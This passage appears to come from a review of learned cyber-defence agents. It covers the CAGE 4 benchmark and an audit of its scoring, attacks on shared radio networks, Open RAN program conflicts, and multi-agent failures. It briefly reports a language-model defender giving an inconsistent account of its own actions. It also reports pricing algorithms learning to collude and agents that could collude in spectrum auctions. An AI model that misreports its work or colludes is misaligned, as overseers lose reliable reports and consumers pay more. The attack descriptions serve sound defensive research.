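| Command | Steps | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse | 2 | Searches one machine for signs of an intruder | The attacker can use the time |
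| Deploy decoy | 2 | Starts a fake service that raises an alert when the attacker tries it | Time, and the attacker can check for decoys and avoid them |
| Remove | 3 | Stops the attacker's processes on one machine | Time, all of it wasted if the attacker has root access |
| Restore | 5 | Returns the machine to an earlier clean state | One point, and nobody can use the machine's services meanwhile |

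CAGE 4 has no command that cuts off a single machine, so a defender has to isolate an intruder by blocking traffic between whole zones, including users' traffic.

Each command also prevents the defender from doing anything else until it finishes. A defender with three zones may have 48 machines to protect. Restoring one takes five steps, during which the defender can do nothing for the other 47, and the attacker needs only four steps to exploit a service on one of those.

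Alerts are a weak guide to which machine needs help. Ordinary users set off false alarms, and alerts do not stay on view, so Rice and colleagues kept a running list of the machines that alerts had named since a defender last cleaned them. In their tests with the standard attacker, the machines on the list were compromised 28.5% of the time, against 20.8% for all the defended machines, and the list missed almost half of the compromised ones. If restoring a compromised machine saves $V$ points, restoring a machine from this list pays only when

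$$0.285\,V > 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad V > 3.5$$

and that leaves out the lost service and the five steps. Analysing the machine first would improve the odds, but it gives the attacker two more steps.

### A new network in every episode

Each episode lasts 500 steps and starts with a newly generated network, with 4 to 16 machines in each zone, so a defender can't memorise the layout. The mission passes through three phases, which change the traffic rules and the penalties for failures in each zone. A simulated user in any zone may open a phishing email and let the attacker in, so blocking the contractor's network, where the attack starts, does not keep the attacker out.

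If the defenders do nothing, they lose 6,593 points per episode on average. They can't expect to reduce the loss to zero, because Singh and colleagues find that the attacker takes about 60 points in the contractor's network, which is undefended.

Defenders learn about each other's zones only from the 8-bit messages. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use two bits per zone. The first is 1 if any machine there seems compromised. The second distinguishes "no compromise" (01) from "no message" (00). Even a defender with three zones has two bits left over, but its messages can't identify the affected machine or the defender's planned response.

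### KEEP, a graph network

King and colleagues designed their defender, KEEP, for networks that change. Most earlier learned defenders represent the network as a fixed list of numbers, in which the first few describe machine 1, the next few describe machine 2, and so on. If an administrator renumbers the machines, such a defender applies what it learned about one machine to another.

1. It draws the network as a graph. Machines, open connections, files and zones are nodes, and links join the ones that belong together.
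2. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describe it, such as its operating system. A graph network averages each node's numbers with those of its neighbours and passes the result through a trained layer. KEEP does this twice, so that a machine's numbers reflect whatever lies within two links of it.
3. A separate summary of the whole graph adds the wider situation, including the phase of the mission.
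4. The same trained function gives every command $a$ on every machine $v$ a score $z_{v,a}$. (A similar function scores blocking and allowing traffic between two zones.) KEEP then draws a command at random, with probability proportional to $e^{z_{v,a}}$.

A new machine only adds scores to step 4, so KEEP needs no retraining when the network grows. Each of the five defenders trained its own copy of this design. The one with the largest network learned to analyse machines more often, while the others relied more on traffic rules.

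The researchers tested the design on the CAGE 2 network by renumbering every machine. The design's average score changed by less than 2%. The score of a version that read the same graph in a fixed order fell to −1,951, almost as bad as the score from choosing commands at random.

Changes in the attacker can be just as damaging. The best CAGE 2 entry had a specialist trained for each of two scripted attackers and guessed which one it was facing. King and colleagues slowed both attackers by making them skip about half their turns, which should have made defence easier. Instead, the entry picked the wrong specialist, and in the worst case its score got 1,982% worse. A version of the graph defender did about as well as before, or better. However, the graph design struggled when the researchers added eight user machines to a network of 13.

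KEEP came fifth of 14 entries in CAGE 4 with a score of −193.68, the best result for a learned policy. The top four entries used hand-written rules, and the winner scored −113.81. None of those four teams released its code, so later researchers compare their work with KEEP rather than with the winner.

### H-MARL Expert, a hierarchy with a hand-written top

Singh and colleagues split the decision into two steps. A master policy first chooses the kind of task, such as investigating or recovering machines. A sub-policy trained for that task then chooses the command and the machine. Each policy therefore has fewer options than a single policy choosing among all 242 commands.

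The wrapper around the policy stores each alert until a defender has dealt with it, and each sub-policy receives only the information relevant to its task. The sub-policy that restores machines, for example, receives information only about machines with clear signs of compromise. To reduce the problem of the shared reward, each defender also trains with its own critic, a neural network that estimates expected reward using observations of only that defender's zones.

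H-MARL Expert uses a master policy that the researchers wrote by following established security practice. H-MARL Meta learns the master policy as well, which is meant to help against unfamiliar attackers. In the researchers' own tests, Expert scores −129.53 and Meta about −182, so the version with the hand-written master scores about 52 points higher. Expert would have come third in the contest had it existed in time.

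H-MARL Expert also wastes less effort on clean machines than KEEP. About 75% of its Removes and Restores targeted compromised machines, compared with at most 33% for KEEP, although different scripts scored the two. The filter on the recovery sub-policy's observations may explain much of this difference. HC-MARL, another hierarchical design from 2026, has a similar filter, and Rice and colleagues point out that its score drops from −146.2 to −388.5 without it. That paper does not report what the hierarchy adds beyond the filter.

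### Tree search and language models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ACDZero*, add planning to a graph-based defender. Their system learns a model that predicts the consequences of a command and uses it to simulate 16 short futures before each decision in training. At each point in a simulated future it tries the command with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

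where $Q$ is the average result of command $a$ so far, $P$ is the policy's prior probability for it, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose the search has tried Restore eight times with an average of 0.5, and Analyse once with an average of 0.4, and the prior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Restore gets 0.75 and Analyse 0.96, so the search looks at Analyse next, although Restore has done better so far. The policy then learns to imitate the search's choices. In operation the defender uses only the trained policy, because searching would be slow.

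Li and colleagues report a score of −150.03 and call it a 29.2% improvement on KEEP. The loss is 22.5% lower than KEEP's, and the larger figure seems to come from dividing by the new loss instead of the old one. Rice and colleagues raise more serious doubts. The spread Li and colleagues give for KEEP is about a third of what Rice and colleagues measured. The version without tree search also has the same mean and spread as KEEP, to the last digit. Separate experiments would hardly ever agree so closely, so both rows probably report one result, and the value of the search remains uncertain. The comparison also leaves out H-MARL Expert, which has a better published score.

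Researchers have used language models in several roles. Jiang and colleagues (2025) used one to write the reward for training a hierarchical team, but they report that reward instead of the CAGE 4 score, so their result can't be compared with other CAGE 4 results. Castro and colleagues (2025) used language models as the defenders themselves, but ran only two episodes against each of five attackers. They grouped 499 of one agent's decisions by the reasons it gave. In one group of 101, the agent wrote that its decoy was still in progress but ordered an Analyse anyway, although the simulator discards orders given while another action is in progress.

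### Orders that disappear

Rice, Park and Kwasinski came across this behaviour while building a tool to measure what a human supervisor adds to a learned defender. They published their audit of the benchmark in November 2026. They began the audit by rerunning the two defenders whose code and trained weights are public.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
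| Reproduced score | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| 95% interval | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |
| Standard attacker, same 100 starting networks | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Harsher attacker, same 100 starting networks | −1115.65 | −842.76 |
| Restores ordered per episode, standard attacker | 77.5 | 37.2 |

Both published scores are valid, but the simulator can penalise a team for an action that never takes place. Suppose a defender begins to restore machine A at step 1, which keeps it busy until step 5. At step 3, a supervisor orders it to restore machine B. The simulator discards the order without an error message, and the log for that step shows only that the agent slept. The team still loses a point for the second Restore. According to the challenge's documentation, agents should wait until they have finished, and its maintainers describe the discarding as intended. But the standard observation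 does not show whether an agent is busy, and the published reward tables omit the penalty.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert both contain code that looks up the busy signal elsewhere and waits. When Rice and colleagues switched that check off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 145.98. H-MARL Expert's extra loss came entirely from penalties, and its agents carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes. So the scores of two runs can differ by more than the defender's whole original loss even when the network fares equally well in both.

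Even the Restores that do run distort the comparison, because each carries a penalty. These penalties account for 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker, and for 40.3 of the 50.9 points that separate it from H-MARL Expert. A penalty is reasonable, since restoring a machine takes it out of service, but it means that most of the gap does not reflect how much better H-MARL Expert keeps attackers out.

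The simulator had had such problems before. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that the CAGE 2 version mislabelled a decoy, reliably penalised only some kinds of break-in, and sometimes failed to show the defender an exploit.

### A scripted supervisor

The audit used a scripted rule in place of a human supervisor. The rule had access to the true state of the network, which no real supervisor has, and ordered a Restore whenever it found a compromised machine, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. Rice and colleagues compared sending each order immediately with holding it until the agent was free.

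| Defender and attacker | No supervisor | Orders sent at once | Orders held | Gain from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, standard | −187 | −200 | −175 | 25.3 |
| H-MARL Expert, standard | −136 | −161 | −133 | 27.6 |
| KEEP, harsher | −1,116 | −663 | −491 | 172.7 |
| H-MARL Expert, harsher | −843 | −744 | −428 | 316.3 |

The last column compares two ways of delivering the supervisor's orders, not the results with and without a supervisor. Against the standard attacker, adding a supervisor with held orders improved the score by only 12.5 points for KEEP and 3.3 for H-MARL Expert, and the second figure is indistinguishable from zero. When orders were sent at once, both scores were worse than with no supervisor, because the charges exceeded what the extra Restores recovered.

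Against the harsher attacker, lost orders mattered far more than charges. Only 60.5% of the orders sent at once to KEEP took effect, and only 35.8% of those sent to H-MARL Expert, whose agents were busy more of the time. The rule also worked as if every order had arrived, so after a lost order it sent that agent nothing for 32 steps. A supervisor that detected the failure and retried would have lost less.

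Another option is to accept an order for a busy agent and deliver it as soon as the agent is free. For KEEP, this worked as well as holding back. H-MARL Expert scored about 30 points lower this way than when it made a fresh decision once the agent was free, perhaps because the situation had changed while the order waited.

The researchers had first drawn the wrong conclusions because orders were being lost. In their first month of tests, H-MARL Expert seemed much harder to direct than KEEP, because the rule recovered only 14% of the damage that the harsher attacker added, against 49% for KEEP. With held orders, it recovered 59% for H-MARL Expert and 67% for KEEP. Sending many orders in a burst had also looked worse than spacing them out, but with held orders the burst did better by 163 points.

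Scores can differ widely even when agents take the same actions on the network. In an extreme case, without the 32-step gap, the rule sent KEEP's agents about 402 orders per episode, of which about 74 ran, and the score was −520. When the orders were held, the agents carried out the same actions in every episode but scored about −193.

### Luck in the score

KEEP draws its commands at random, so two runs on the same starting network soon go different ways, and the attacker and the users respond differently too. Rice and colleagues separated this effect from differences between networks by running the same 100 starting networks four times. Scores varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points between runs on one network and 21.03 between networks. The share of the variance that comes from KEEP's own sampling is therefore

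$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} = 88.9\%$$

with an interval of 71.6% to 99.8%. A few wild episodes account for part of this, but without the five most variable networks the share is still 72%.

An average over 100 episodes then has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the top contest entries vary as much as KEEP does, the 4.65-point gap between first and second place is too small to show which is better. Making KEEP always take its most probable command removes the randomness from its choices, but lowers its score from −187 to −552.

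A defender's score also depends on chance during training. The training program released with KEEP uses a single network layout and discards 20 of every 25 episodes it generates, though nobody outside the team knows whether it produced the released weights. After partially repairing the program, the researchers trained KEEP from scratch three times, each for as long as the program's comments suggest, and got scores of −317, −219 and −190. A published score from a single training run could fall anywhere in that range.

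Rice and colleagues also checked five published tables of CAGE 4 results. To compare two scores, a reader needs to know which version of each defender ran, which attacker it faced, how the researchers sampled its actions, what they scored, and how much the results varied. None of the tables gives all of this. The audit covers only one simulator and two learned defenders.

### From the simulator to a real network

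The standard attacker in CAGE 4 does less damage than its simulated tools allow. The researchers built a harsher attacker by changing only the probabilities of its actions. When the standard attacker gains root on a machine in a subnet it has not yet scanned, it uses half its moves there for more scanning. The harsher attacker uses 5% for scanning and the rest to disrupt operations and degrade services. It also tends to return to machines it already controls. These changes multiplied both defenders' losses by about six, although neither attacker adapts to the defenders.

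A different attack script can also make a defender look better. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from Trident, a 2026 framework for finding weaknesses in learned defenders, and seven of them did less damage than CAGE 4's standard attacker. A good CAGE 4 score is therefore evidence of how well a defender handles one attacker, and a company may face attackers that behave differently.

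Some findings are more likely to carry over to real networks. A defender that treats machine numbers as meaningful will fail on any network where the numbers change. Any system that silently discards orders will mislead whoever sends them, and reinstalling a real machine also takes time. These findings depend on how the software works and hardly at all on the penalties or alarm rates that the simulator's designers chose.

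Absolute performance is much harder to transfer from the simulator to a real network. King and colleagues acknowledge that engineers would still have to translate the simulator's simple commands into real security rules, and that nobody has studied how such agents would affect the people who use the network. In the simulator, for instance, Restore always works, while a real backup may be out of date or already infected. CAGE 4 networks have at most 128 machines, while a real defender may have to choose among thousands. Variation between runs would also matter more, because a company can't average its losses over 100 versions of the same attack.

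Rice and colleagues know of no learned defender in production, and cite two surveys from 2023 that place the field at the research stage. The surveys are too old to rule out a recent deployment, and a company might not announce one. Researchers can't train an agent against live intrusions on a working network, so some now test whether a defender trained in one simulator works in another, as Saika and colleagues did in September 2026. These tests compare two scores, so their usefulness depends on how informative those scores are.

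## Attacks on shared radio networks and the agents that defend them

The radios in a wireless network run software with flaws, like the machines in CAGE 4, and an intruder can take them over. An attacker can also disrupt the network from outside by transmitting nearby, which no patch prevents. Agents that share a band choose frequencies partly from what other radios report, so a false report can mislead them even if every honest agent works as designed.

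### Four attacks and their symptoms

| Attack | What the other agents observe | The wrong decision | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False sensing report | A sensor reports a radar that isn't there, or misses one that is | Leave a free channel idle, or transmit over the radar | Compare sensors that should receive the same signal |
| Imitation of an incumbent | A real signal that resembles a radar's | Clear the channel for nobody | Work out where the signal comes from |
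| Jamming | Lost packets and more noise than usual | Wait for the channel to clear, or raise power and disturb the neighbours | Compare signal strength with the error rate, then change frequency unpredictably |
| Compromised radio | Well-formed messages from a known member of the network | Give up channels to it, or send traffic through it | Compare its announcements with its transmissions, and verify its software |

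Imitated radar signals are hard to detect in a scheme like CBRS, because its database can't check whether a ship is there. It could instead compare signal strength at different coastal sensors to distinguish a distant radar from a nearby imitation. Suppose two sensors are 30 km apart and signal power falls with the square of distance. A radar 40 km out to sea, directly opposite the first sensor, is 50 km from the second, so the first receives it about 1.6 times as strongly. If a small transmitter is 1 km from the first sensor and about 30 km from the second, the first receives it about 900 times as strongly. An attacker could still pass this test by transmitting from a boat far enough offshore.

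A network can resist jamming by hopping between frequencies in a secret order. Consider again a 10 MHz channel with 1 unit of noise and a wanted signal of 15 units, which can carry at most 40 megabits per second. A jamming signal of 15 units on that channel cuts the maximum to 9.5 megabits per second. If the network hops at random among ten such channels, the jammer's best strategy is to spread its 15 units evenly over all ten, which leaves an average maximum of 28 megabits per second.

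Frequency hopping is hard to combine with cooperation, though. Networks that announce their next frequencies, as in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, can avoid interfering with each other, but a jammer that receives the announcements can target those frequencies. A compromised member of the network would also receive them. Its claims about its own traffic are hard to check, like the unverified score reports in that contest, because neighbours can measure only what it transmits.

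### Voting among sensors

Suppose five sensors monitor a channel for radar, and a database decides by majority vote whether the channel is clear. If the radar is transmitting and two compromised sensors report a clear channel, the three uncompromised sensors outvote them and the database keeps other users off the channel. If an attacker controls a third sensor, the false reports win three to two, and the database lets other users transmit over the radar.

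That calculation assumes honest sensors never miss the radar. If each one independently detects it 90% of the time, the vote becomes less reliable well before the attacker controls a majority of the sensors.

| Sensors that falsely report "clear" | Chance that the majority detects the radar |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% |
| 1 | 94.8% |
| 2 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 0% |

With two false reports, the majority is correct only if all three honest sensors are right, which has probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

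The database could clear the channel on fewer reports, which would make a radar harder to hide but easier to fake. If it needs reports from $k$ of the five sensors, then $k$ compromised sensors can fake a radar, and $6-k$ can hide one if the honest sensors make no mistakes. At $k = 1$, an attacker would need all five sensors to hide a radar but only one to clear the channel.

Reputation weighting gives less weight to reports from sensors that have been wrong before. For example, five sensors might each start with a weight of 1, which is halved whenever a sensor's report disagrees with the outcome. If two of them send false reports three times in a row, their weights fall to 1/8 each. If a third sensor then joins them, the false reports weigh 1.25 in total and the two correct reports weigh 2, so the correct reports win a vote they would have lost 3 to 2 by simple counting.

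The same arithmetic works against the honest sensors if false ones start with a majority. Three false sensors out of five win every vote, so the two honest ones appear wrong each time and their weights drop to 1/8 each. Even if the operator then repairs one of the three, the three honest sensors have a combined weight of 1.25, against 2 for the remaining false ones. Sensors can also report honestly for months and then send false reports together at full weight. A sensor also loses weight for a correct report if it is the only one close enough to detect a ship, because the others outvote it.

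The operator therefore needs to learn some outcomes independently of the vote, for instance by sending test signals at known times. This helps as long as a compromised sensor can't distinguish a test signal from a real radar signal.

### Drones with malware already inside

In *Canaries and Whistles*, Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) study how to defend the drone network in CAGE Challenge 3, which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group ran from September 2022 to January 2023. The challenge simulates 18 drones that provide communications after a disaster. Every drone's firmware contains malware hidden during manufacture, which the defenders can push back but can't remove for good.

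The drones move around a square 100 units wide, each with a radio range of 30 units, and relay messages between drones that are out of each other's range. At every step, each drone has a message for another drone picked at random. The malware also has a 5% chance per step of waking on a random drone and replacing the defender agent there. It then breaks into neighbours, floods the network with traffic, blocks other drones or silently intercepts messages. The drones' detection tool flags every flood and half of the break-in attempts, but never an interception. It also wrongly flags 15% of the defenders' attempts to retake a drone.

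The team loses a point for every message that is blocked, is intercepted or fails to arrive. With 18 messages a step and 500 steps, the worst possible score is −9,000. Even without malware, the average score is −355 because some drones are out of reach.

In the researchers' hand-written defence, a healthy drone's agent broadcasts its identity number (the "canary") at every step. Malware that takes over the drone replaces the agent, so the broadcasts stop. The neighbours notice and broadcast a warning with the silent drone's number (the "whistle"), which other drones repeat. An agent that receives the warning usually blocks the silent drone's traffic first, then retakes control of the drone and unblocks it. Two five-bit identity numbers and one extra bit fit into the 16 bits that a drone may broadcast per step. When there is nothing to repair elsewhere, the agent clears its own drone of intruders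 who don't yet have full control.

The learned defenders use PPO, the policy-training method that Elliott and colleagues also applied to their radars. The scores below are averages over 1,000 runs, and the last column shows them divided by 9,000.

| Defence | Score | Messages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| Learned, no broadcasts | −7,618 | 85% |
| Only clear one's own drone | −7,397 | 82% |
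| Learned, with better observations | −6,884 | 76% |
| Learned, with broadcasts | −6,745 | 75% |
| Canaries and whistles | −1,578 | 18% |
| Mixed team of 7 hand-written and 11 learned agents | −1,488 | 17% |

The basic learned agent had no record of which neighbours had broadcast a moment earlier, so it could not detect when one went quiet. For the mixed team, Hicks and colleagues trained one learned agent among 17 hand-written ones, then gradually increased the number of learned agents. They also gave the learned agents a running list of neighbours that needed repair, which ordinary code compiled from the canaries and whistles. These agents therefore relied on the hand-written detector and learned mostly how to respond to it.

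The mixed team's lead of 90 points is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. But the researchers compared several mixtures and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate the lead. They also recommend removing the penalty for unreachable drones from the training reward, although in their own comparison the average score was 114 points worse without it.

Kiely and colleagues found that hierarchies of learned policies did best in the second CAGE challenge, which had a single defender. Hand-written rules did best in the third and fourth, which needed teams of defenders. One plausible reason is that a programmer can decide what a message means, while agents that learn together have to discover a meaning and stick to it.

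The malware in the challenge never exploits the protocol. Real malware could keep broadcasting a captured drone's number, or raise false warnings about healthy drones, and a single warning is enough to make other drones act. Requiring two neighbours to agree would prevent one drone's false warning from triggering a response, but a drone at the edge of the swarm may have only one neighbour. Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to exploit the protocol, but they leave the problem for future work.

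### Programs that tune the same base stations

Agents can also disrupt each other even when none of them is hostile. In an open radio access network (Open RAN), standard interfaces let a phone company build base stations from different manufacturers' parts. A controller collects measurements from the base stations and runs separate control programs, called xApps, that adjust things such as power, antenna tilt and the handover of phones between cells. Each xApp makes a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Different companies may write the xApps, and each xApp has its own target.

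Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, explain the three kinds of conflict that the industry's specification distinguishes:

- In a direct conflict, two programs set the same parameter, such as transmit power, to different values.
- In an indirect conflict, one program's change harms a measure that another program looks after. A coverage program may tilt an antenna, for example, and cause dropped calls that the handover program should prevent.
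- In an implicit conflict, the harm comes through a connection that nobody had recorded. A load-balancing program may move phones to a neighbouring cell just as an energy-saving program turns down the power there.

The paper cites sandbox tests in which two harmless programs, one for throughput and one for energy, halved throughput once their decisions began to oscillate.

Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise conflicts, using synthetic data and a simulation of central Dublin. In the simulation, the best network classified every case correctly in 0.12 milliseconds, compared with 0.41 milliseconds for a rule-based program. But the training labels came from that program's rules, so the networks could at best match its classifications, and 0.41 milliseconds is already far below the controller's shortest cycle. Speed may matter more with dozens of xApps, because the rules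 then have more combinations to check.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results here, because most moments contain no conflict. On synthetic data with ten programs and a medium rate of conflict, a plain graph network was right 97% of the time but scored only 67% on a measure that gives rare kinds of conflict equal weight.

Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, moved from simulation to a real 5G base station with five phones. One program divided the cell's capacity among three groups of users, giving no group more than 39%. Another program guaranteed one user in each group 40% of the whole cell's capacity, so each guarantee exceeded its group's share and the three together came to 120% of the capacity. In 17 minutes, the detector logged 147 conflicts between a guarantee and a group's share, and 49 between the combined guarantees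 and the total capacity. The three-to-one ratio follows from the set-up, which had three group shares and one total to exceed.

These counts show that the detector works on real equipment, but they can't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary service. The detector also labelled 11 cases as implicit conflicts because shares kept changing back and forth. Sinha and colleagues warn that variable traffic could have caused these changes, and they did not measure harm to users. The base station rejected 11 of the 207 guarantees because a phone had reconnected under a new number. The detector still counted conflicts from the rejected guarantees, which never took effect.

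### One program saves energy while another improves coverage

Even with a detector, the controller must still decide what to do. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a direct conflict over transmit power. A coverage program requests an increase of 1 decibel, or 26% more power, because some phones have a weak signal. In the same half-second cycle, an energy-saving program requests a decrease of 1 decibel.

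If the controller carries out both requests, they cancel, and the phones stay as they were. If it always favours coverage, it never saves energy. Whether the cut is safe depends on the weakest signal in the cell. Suppose that signal should stay at or above −95 dBm (dBm is a scale of received power on which values closer to zero are stronger here). With both requests in force, the predicted signal equals the current one, and in calibration runs 95% of such predictions were within 3.36 decibels. The controller then follows these rules:

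1. At −91.64 dBm or above, even a bad error leaves the signal strong enough, so both requests go through.
2. Below −98.36 dBm, even a lucky error leaves it too weak. The controller sends the increase and blocks the cut, or as much of it as necessary.
3. In between, it sends only the increase and waits for new measurements, for at most two cycles.
4. If the case is still unclear after that, it allows only as much of the cut as is safe. At −92.5 dBm, the increase raises the signal to −91.5, and subtracting 3.36 for error gives −94.86. That leaves room for a cut of 0.14 decibels.

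The researchers compared this method with two simpler policies in 20 simulated runs, with 13 base stations and 117 phones.

| Policy | Throughput, Mbit/s | Energy, joules | Decisions with the weakest signal below −95 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out every request | 68.40 | 4,512.7 | 92.8% |
| Always favour coverage | 76.80 | 4,425.6 | 78.5% |
| Triage by confidence | 80.15 | 4,396.3 | 58.2% |

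Triage performed best on every measure, although it used only 0.7% less energy than always favouring coverage. Oddly, always favouring coverage used less energy than carrying out every request, even though it blocks the energy-saving program each time.

The claim of 30% fewer interventions depends on how interventions are defined. In one run with 400 conflicts, the controller stepped in 280 times, waited 101 times and let both requests through 19 times. Waiting also withholds the power cut, so the programs still don't get what they asked for. If waits count as interventions, the reduction is 4.75%, as Wadud and colleagues acknowledge.

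The 95% figure holds only while future errors resemble past ones. A phone or program that falsified the signal reports could therefore get the controller to approve an unsafe cut.

Other designs look for conflicts before a program is deployed. PACIFISTA runs programs in a sandbox and measures how badly they conflict, but it doesn't resolve individual conflicts during operation, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026). *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (2026) adds that such systems can't check afterwards whether a conflict was as mild as predicted.

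### Security checks inside the controller

Attackers can target xApps or use them to attack the network, and defenders can use them to protect it. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) describes experiments in which malicious xApps corrupted the radio data that the controller relies on, and others in which xApps served as sensors to detect jamming.

In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) combine three checks because each catches something the others miss. The first compares incoming messages with known malicious patterns. The second uses a neural network to detect measurements that don't fit recent ones. The third requests a hash of a running xApp's code from the xApp itself and compares it with a trusted record. On a test network with 500 emulated phones,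 the checks added less than 80 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable for a program that makes one decision a second, but too long for one with a 10-millisecond cycle.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the program, but not that its decisions are good. If the hash doesn't match, shutting the program down at once could interrupt service. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes that the controller could instead take the program out of the control loop and keep observing it, or limit what it may change until it passes the check again.

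### When congestion, a fault and an attack look alike

Packets can be lost because too many people are using the network, an antenna has failed, or somebody is jamming the network. A response that works for one of these causes can do harm if the cause is different.

| Real cause | Mistaken for | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Congestion | Radios wait longer and longer before they transmit, so the jammer silences them with little effort |
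| Congestion | An attack | The network blocks real users at its busiest time |
| A broken antenna | An attack | A healthy program or radio loses its privileges, and nobody repairs the antenna |
| An intruder | A fault | A restart disconnects everyone, and the intruder comes back through the same flaw |

The network's own programs can also cause problems that look like attacks. A small change in power can cause failed handovers seconds later, and by then other programs have made changes too. Suppose an energy-saving program turns down a cell's power, and forty phones at its edge lose their connection and all try to reconnect at once. A security program that monitors only connection attempts may classify the burst as an attack and block the phones. A shared log of recent parameter changes would show the power reduction that caused it.

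A base station reserves memory for each phone that begins to connect, so a hostile device can use it all up by starting connections that it never completes. A crowd at a stadium also produces many attempts at once, but most of its phones finish connecting. *StormShield* (Giustini, Lacava and colleagues, 2026) presents an xApp designed to distinguish these crowds from attacks. It counts the connection attempts in each tenth of a second and measures the share that succeed. It also groups attempts by signal strength and a rough measure of distance, then temporarily blocks the group that looks hostile.

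On a real 5G testbed, StormShield stopped 57 of 60 attacks and raised no false alarms in 60 runs without an attack. It stopped them in about a tenth of a second on average, roughly a third of the time the attacks needed to fill the memory. But the fingerprint is coarse, so in 17% to 25% of runs, depending on the scenario, StormShield also blocked a legitimate phone whose signal resembled the attacker's. When the researchers moved the phone among five places, it connected on the first attempt 80% of the time on average, but only 60% of the time in the worst place.

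In tuning runs, raising the threshold from three attempts to ten increased the share of attacks missed from zero to 71%. With both alarm thresholds at their most sensitive, every run without an attack produced a false alarm.

StormShield has not yet been tested on a crowded network, because each run included only one legitimate phone. It raised no false alarms in 60 quiet runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Suppose the rate is 1% during busy periods and one burst in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 bursts, StormShield would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

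Whether to act on such alarms depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an attack would cut off 100 phones for ten minutes, a loss of 1,000 phone-minutes. If a wrong block would cut off five phones for two minutes, blocking reduces the expected loss whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. If a wrong block would cut off 50 phones for ten minutes, the chance has to be above one in three. An agent can therefore act on weak evidence if its response is narrow and brief. StormShield's blocks expire, but each new detection extends them. Giustini and colleagues show that larger extensions keep a fingerprint, and any legitimate phone that shares it, blocked for longer after the attack has ended.

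## Failures that arise from many agents acting together

Some failures appear only when several agents act at once, even if each works as designed. Testing an agent alone misses these failures because nothing around it adapts to what it does. The two Open RAN programs that halved throughput by working against each other could each have passed when tested alone.

### Plans that work separately but not together

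Agents with a shared goal often miscoordinate because several joint plans would achieve the goal and each agent follows its part of a different plan. Hammond and colleagues contrast this with two-player games of pure conflict, where a designer can train an agent to use a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. With a shared goal, the right action depends on what the partner does, so a designer who doesn't know the partner can't guarantee a result in this way.

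In one demonstration, two language models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained to pull over to the right, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

In a common coordination failure, two defenders chase the same intruder and leave another free. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) simulated four defenders protecting a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, with the same cheap language model running every agent. It compared three ways to divide the work.

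- When each defender scored the possible tasks and took its own favourite, intruders got through in 29% of episodes.
- When the defenders used those scores as bids in an auction, so that no two took the same task, intruders got through in 15%.
- When one defender acted as commander and assigned every task, intruders got through in 32%.

The first two teams used the same model and scoring method, so the auction explains the drop from 29% to 15%. Testing a single defender could not have revealed this difference.

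Poor communication also affected the commander most. A short radio range raised its breach rate by 18 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 36), and false reports from one compromised defender raised it by 12. The auction team's rate never changed by more than 5 points. Ullah and colleagues call their simulation deliberately simplified, and it favours language models by pausing while they compute. A decision took a median of 2 seconds but advanced the simulation by only a tenth of a second.

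### Incentives to compete and to collude

Conflict arises when each agent gains by taking more but all of them end up worse off than they could have been. This happens when two networks both spread their power over a band, and it happened with the selfish modes in the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge. Testing a radio alone can encourage this behaviour, because a radio with a band to itself should use all of it. Volunteer maintainers' time is also a shared resource. Each company that scans open-source software benefits from reporting its findings quickly, but together the companies' reports fill the maintainers' queue.

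Language models have managed shared resources badly. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of models had to share a lake's fish or a pasture, or limit pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Models have since improved a lot, so that figure is probably out of date.

The threat of retaliation can hold two networks to a fair split of a band, but it can also sustain collusion. It can keep two sellers' prices high, because a price cut wins no customers if the rival matches it at once. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt automatic pricing widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. The study inferred collusion from the margins. An algorithm can learn to keep prices high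 without anyone intending it.

Agents that bid for spectrum could collude by taking turns to stay out of auctions. Suppose two agents value a channel at 10 and 8. In a second-price auction, the seller receives 8 if both bid honestly. If the weaker bidder stays out of this auction and the stronger one stays out of the next, the seller receives only the minimum price in both.

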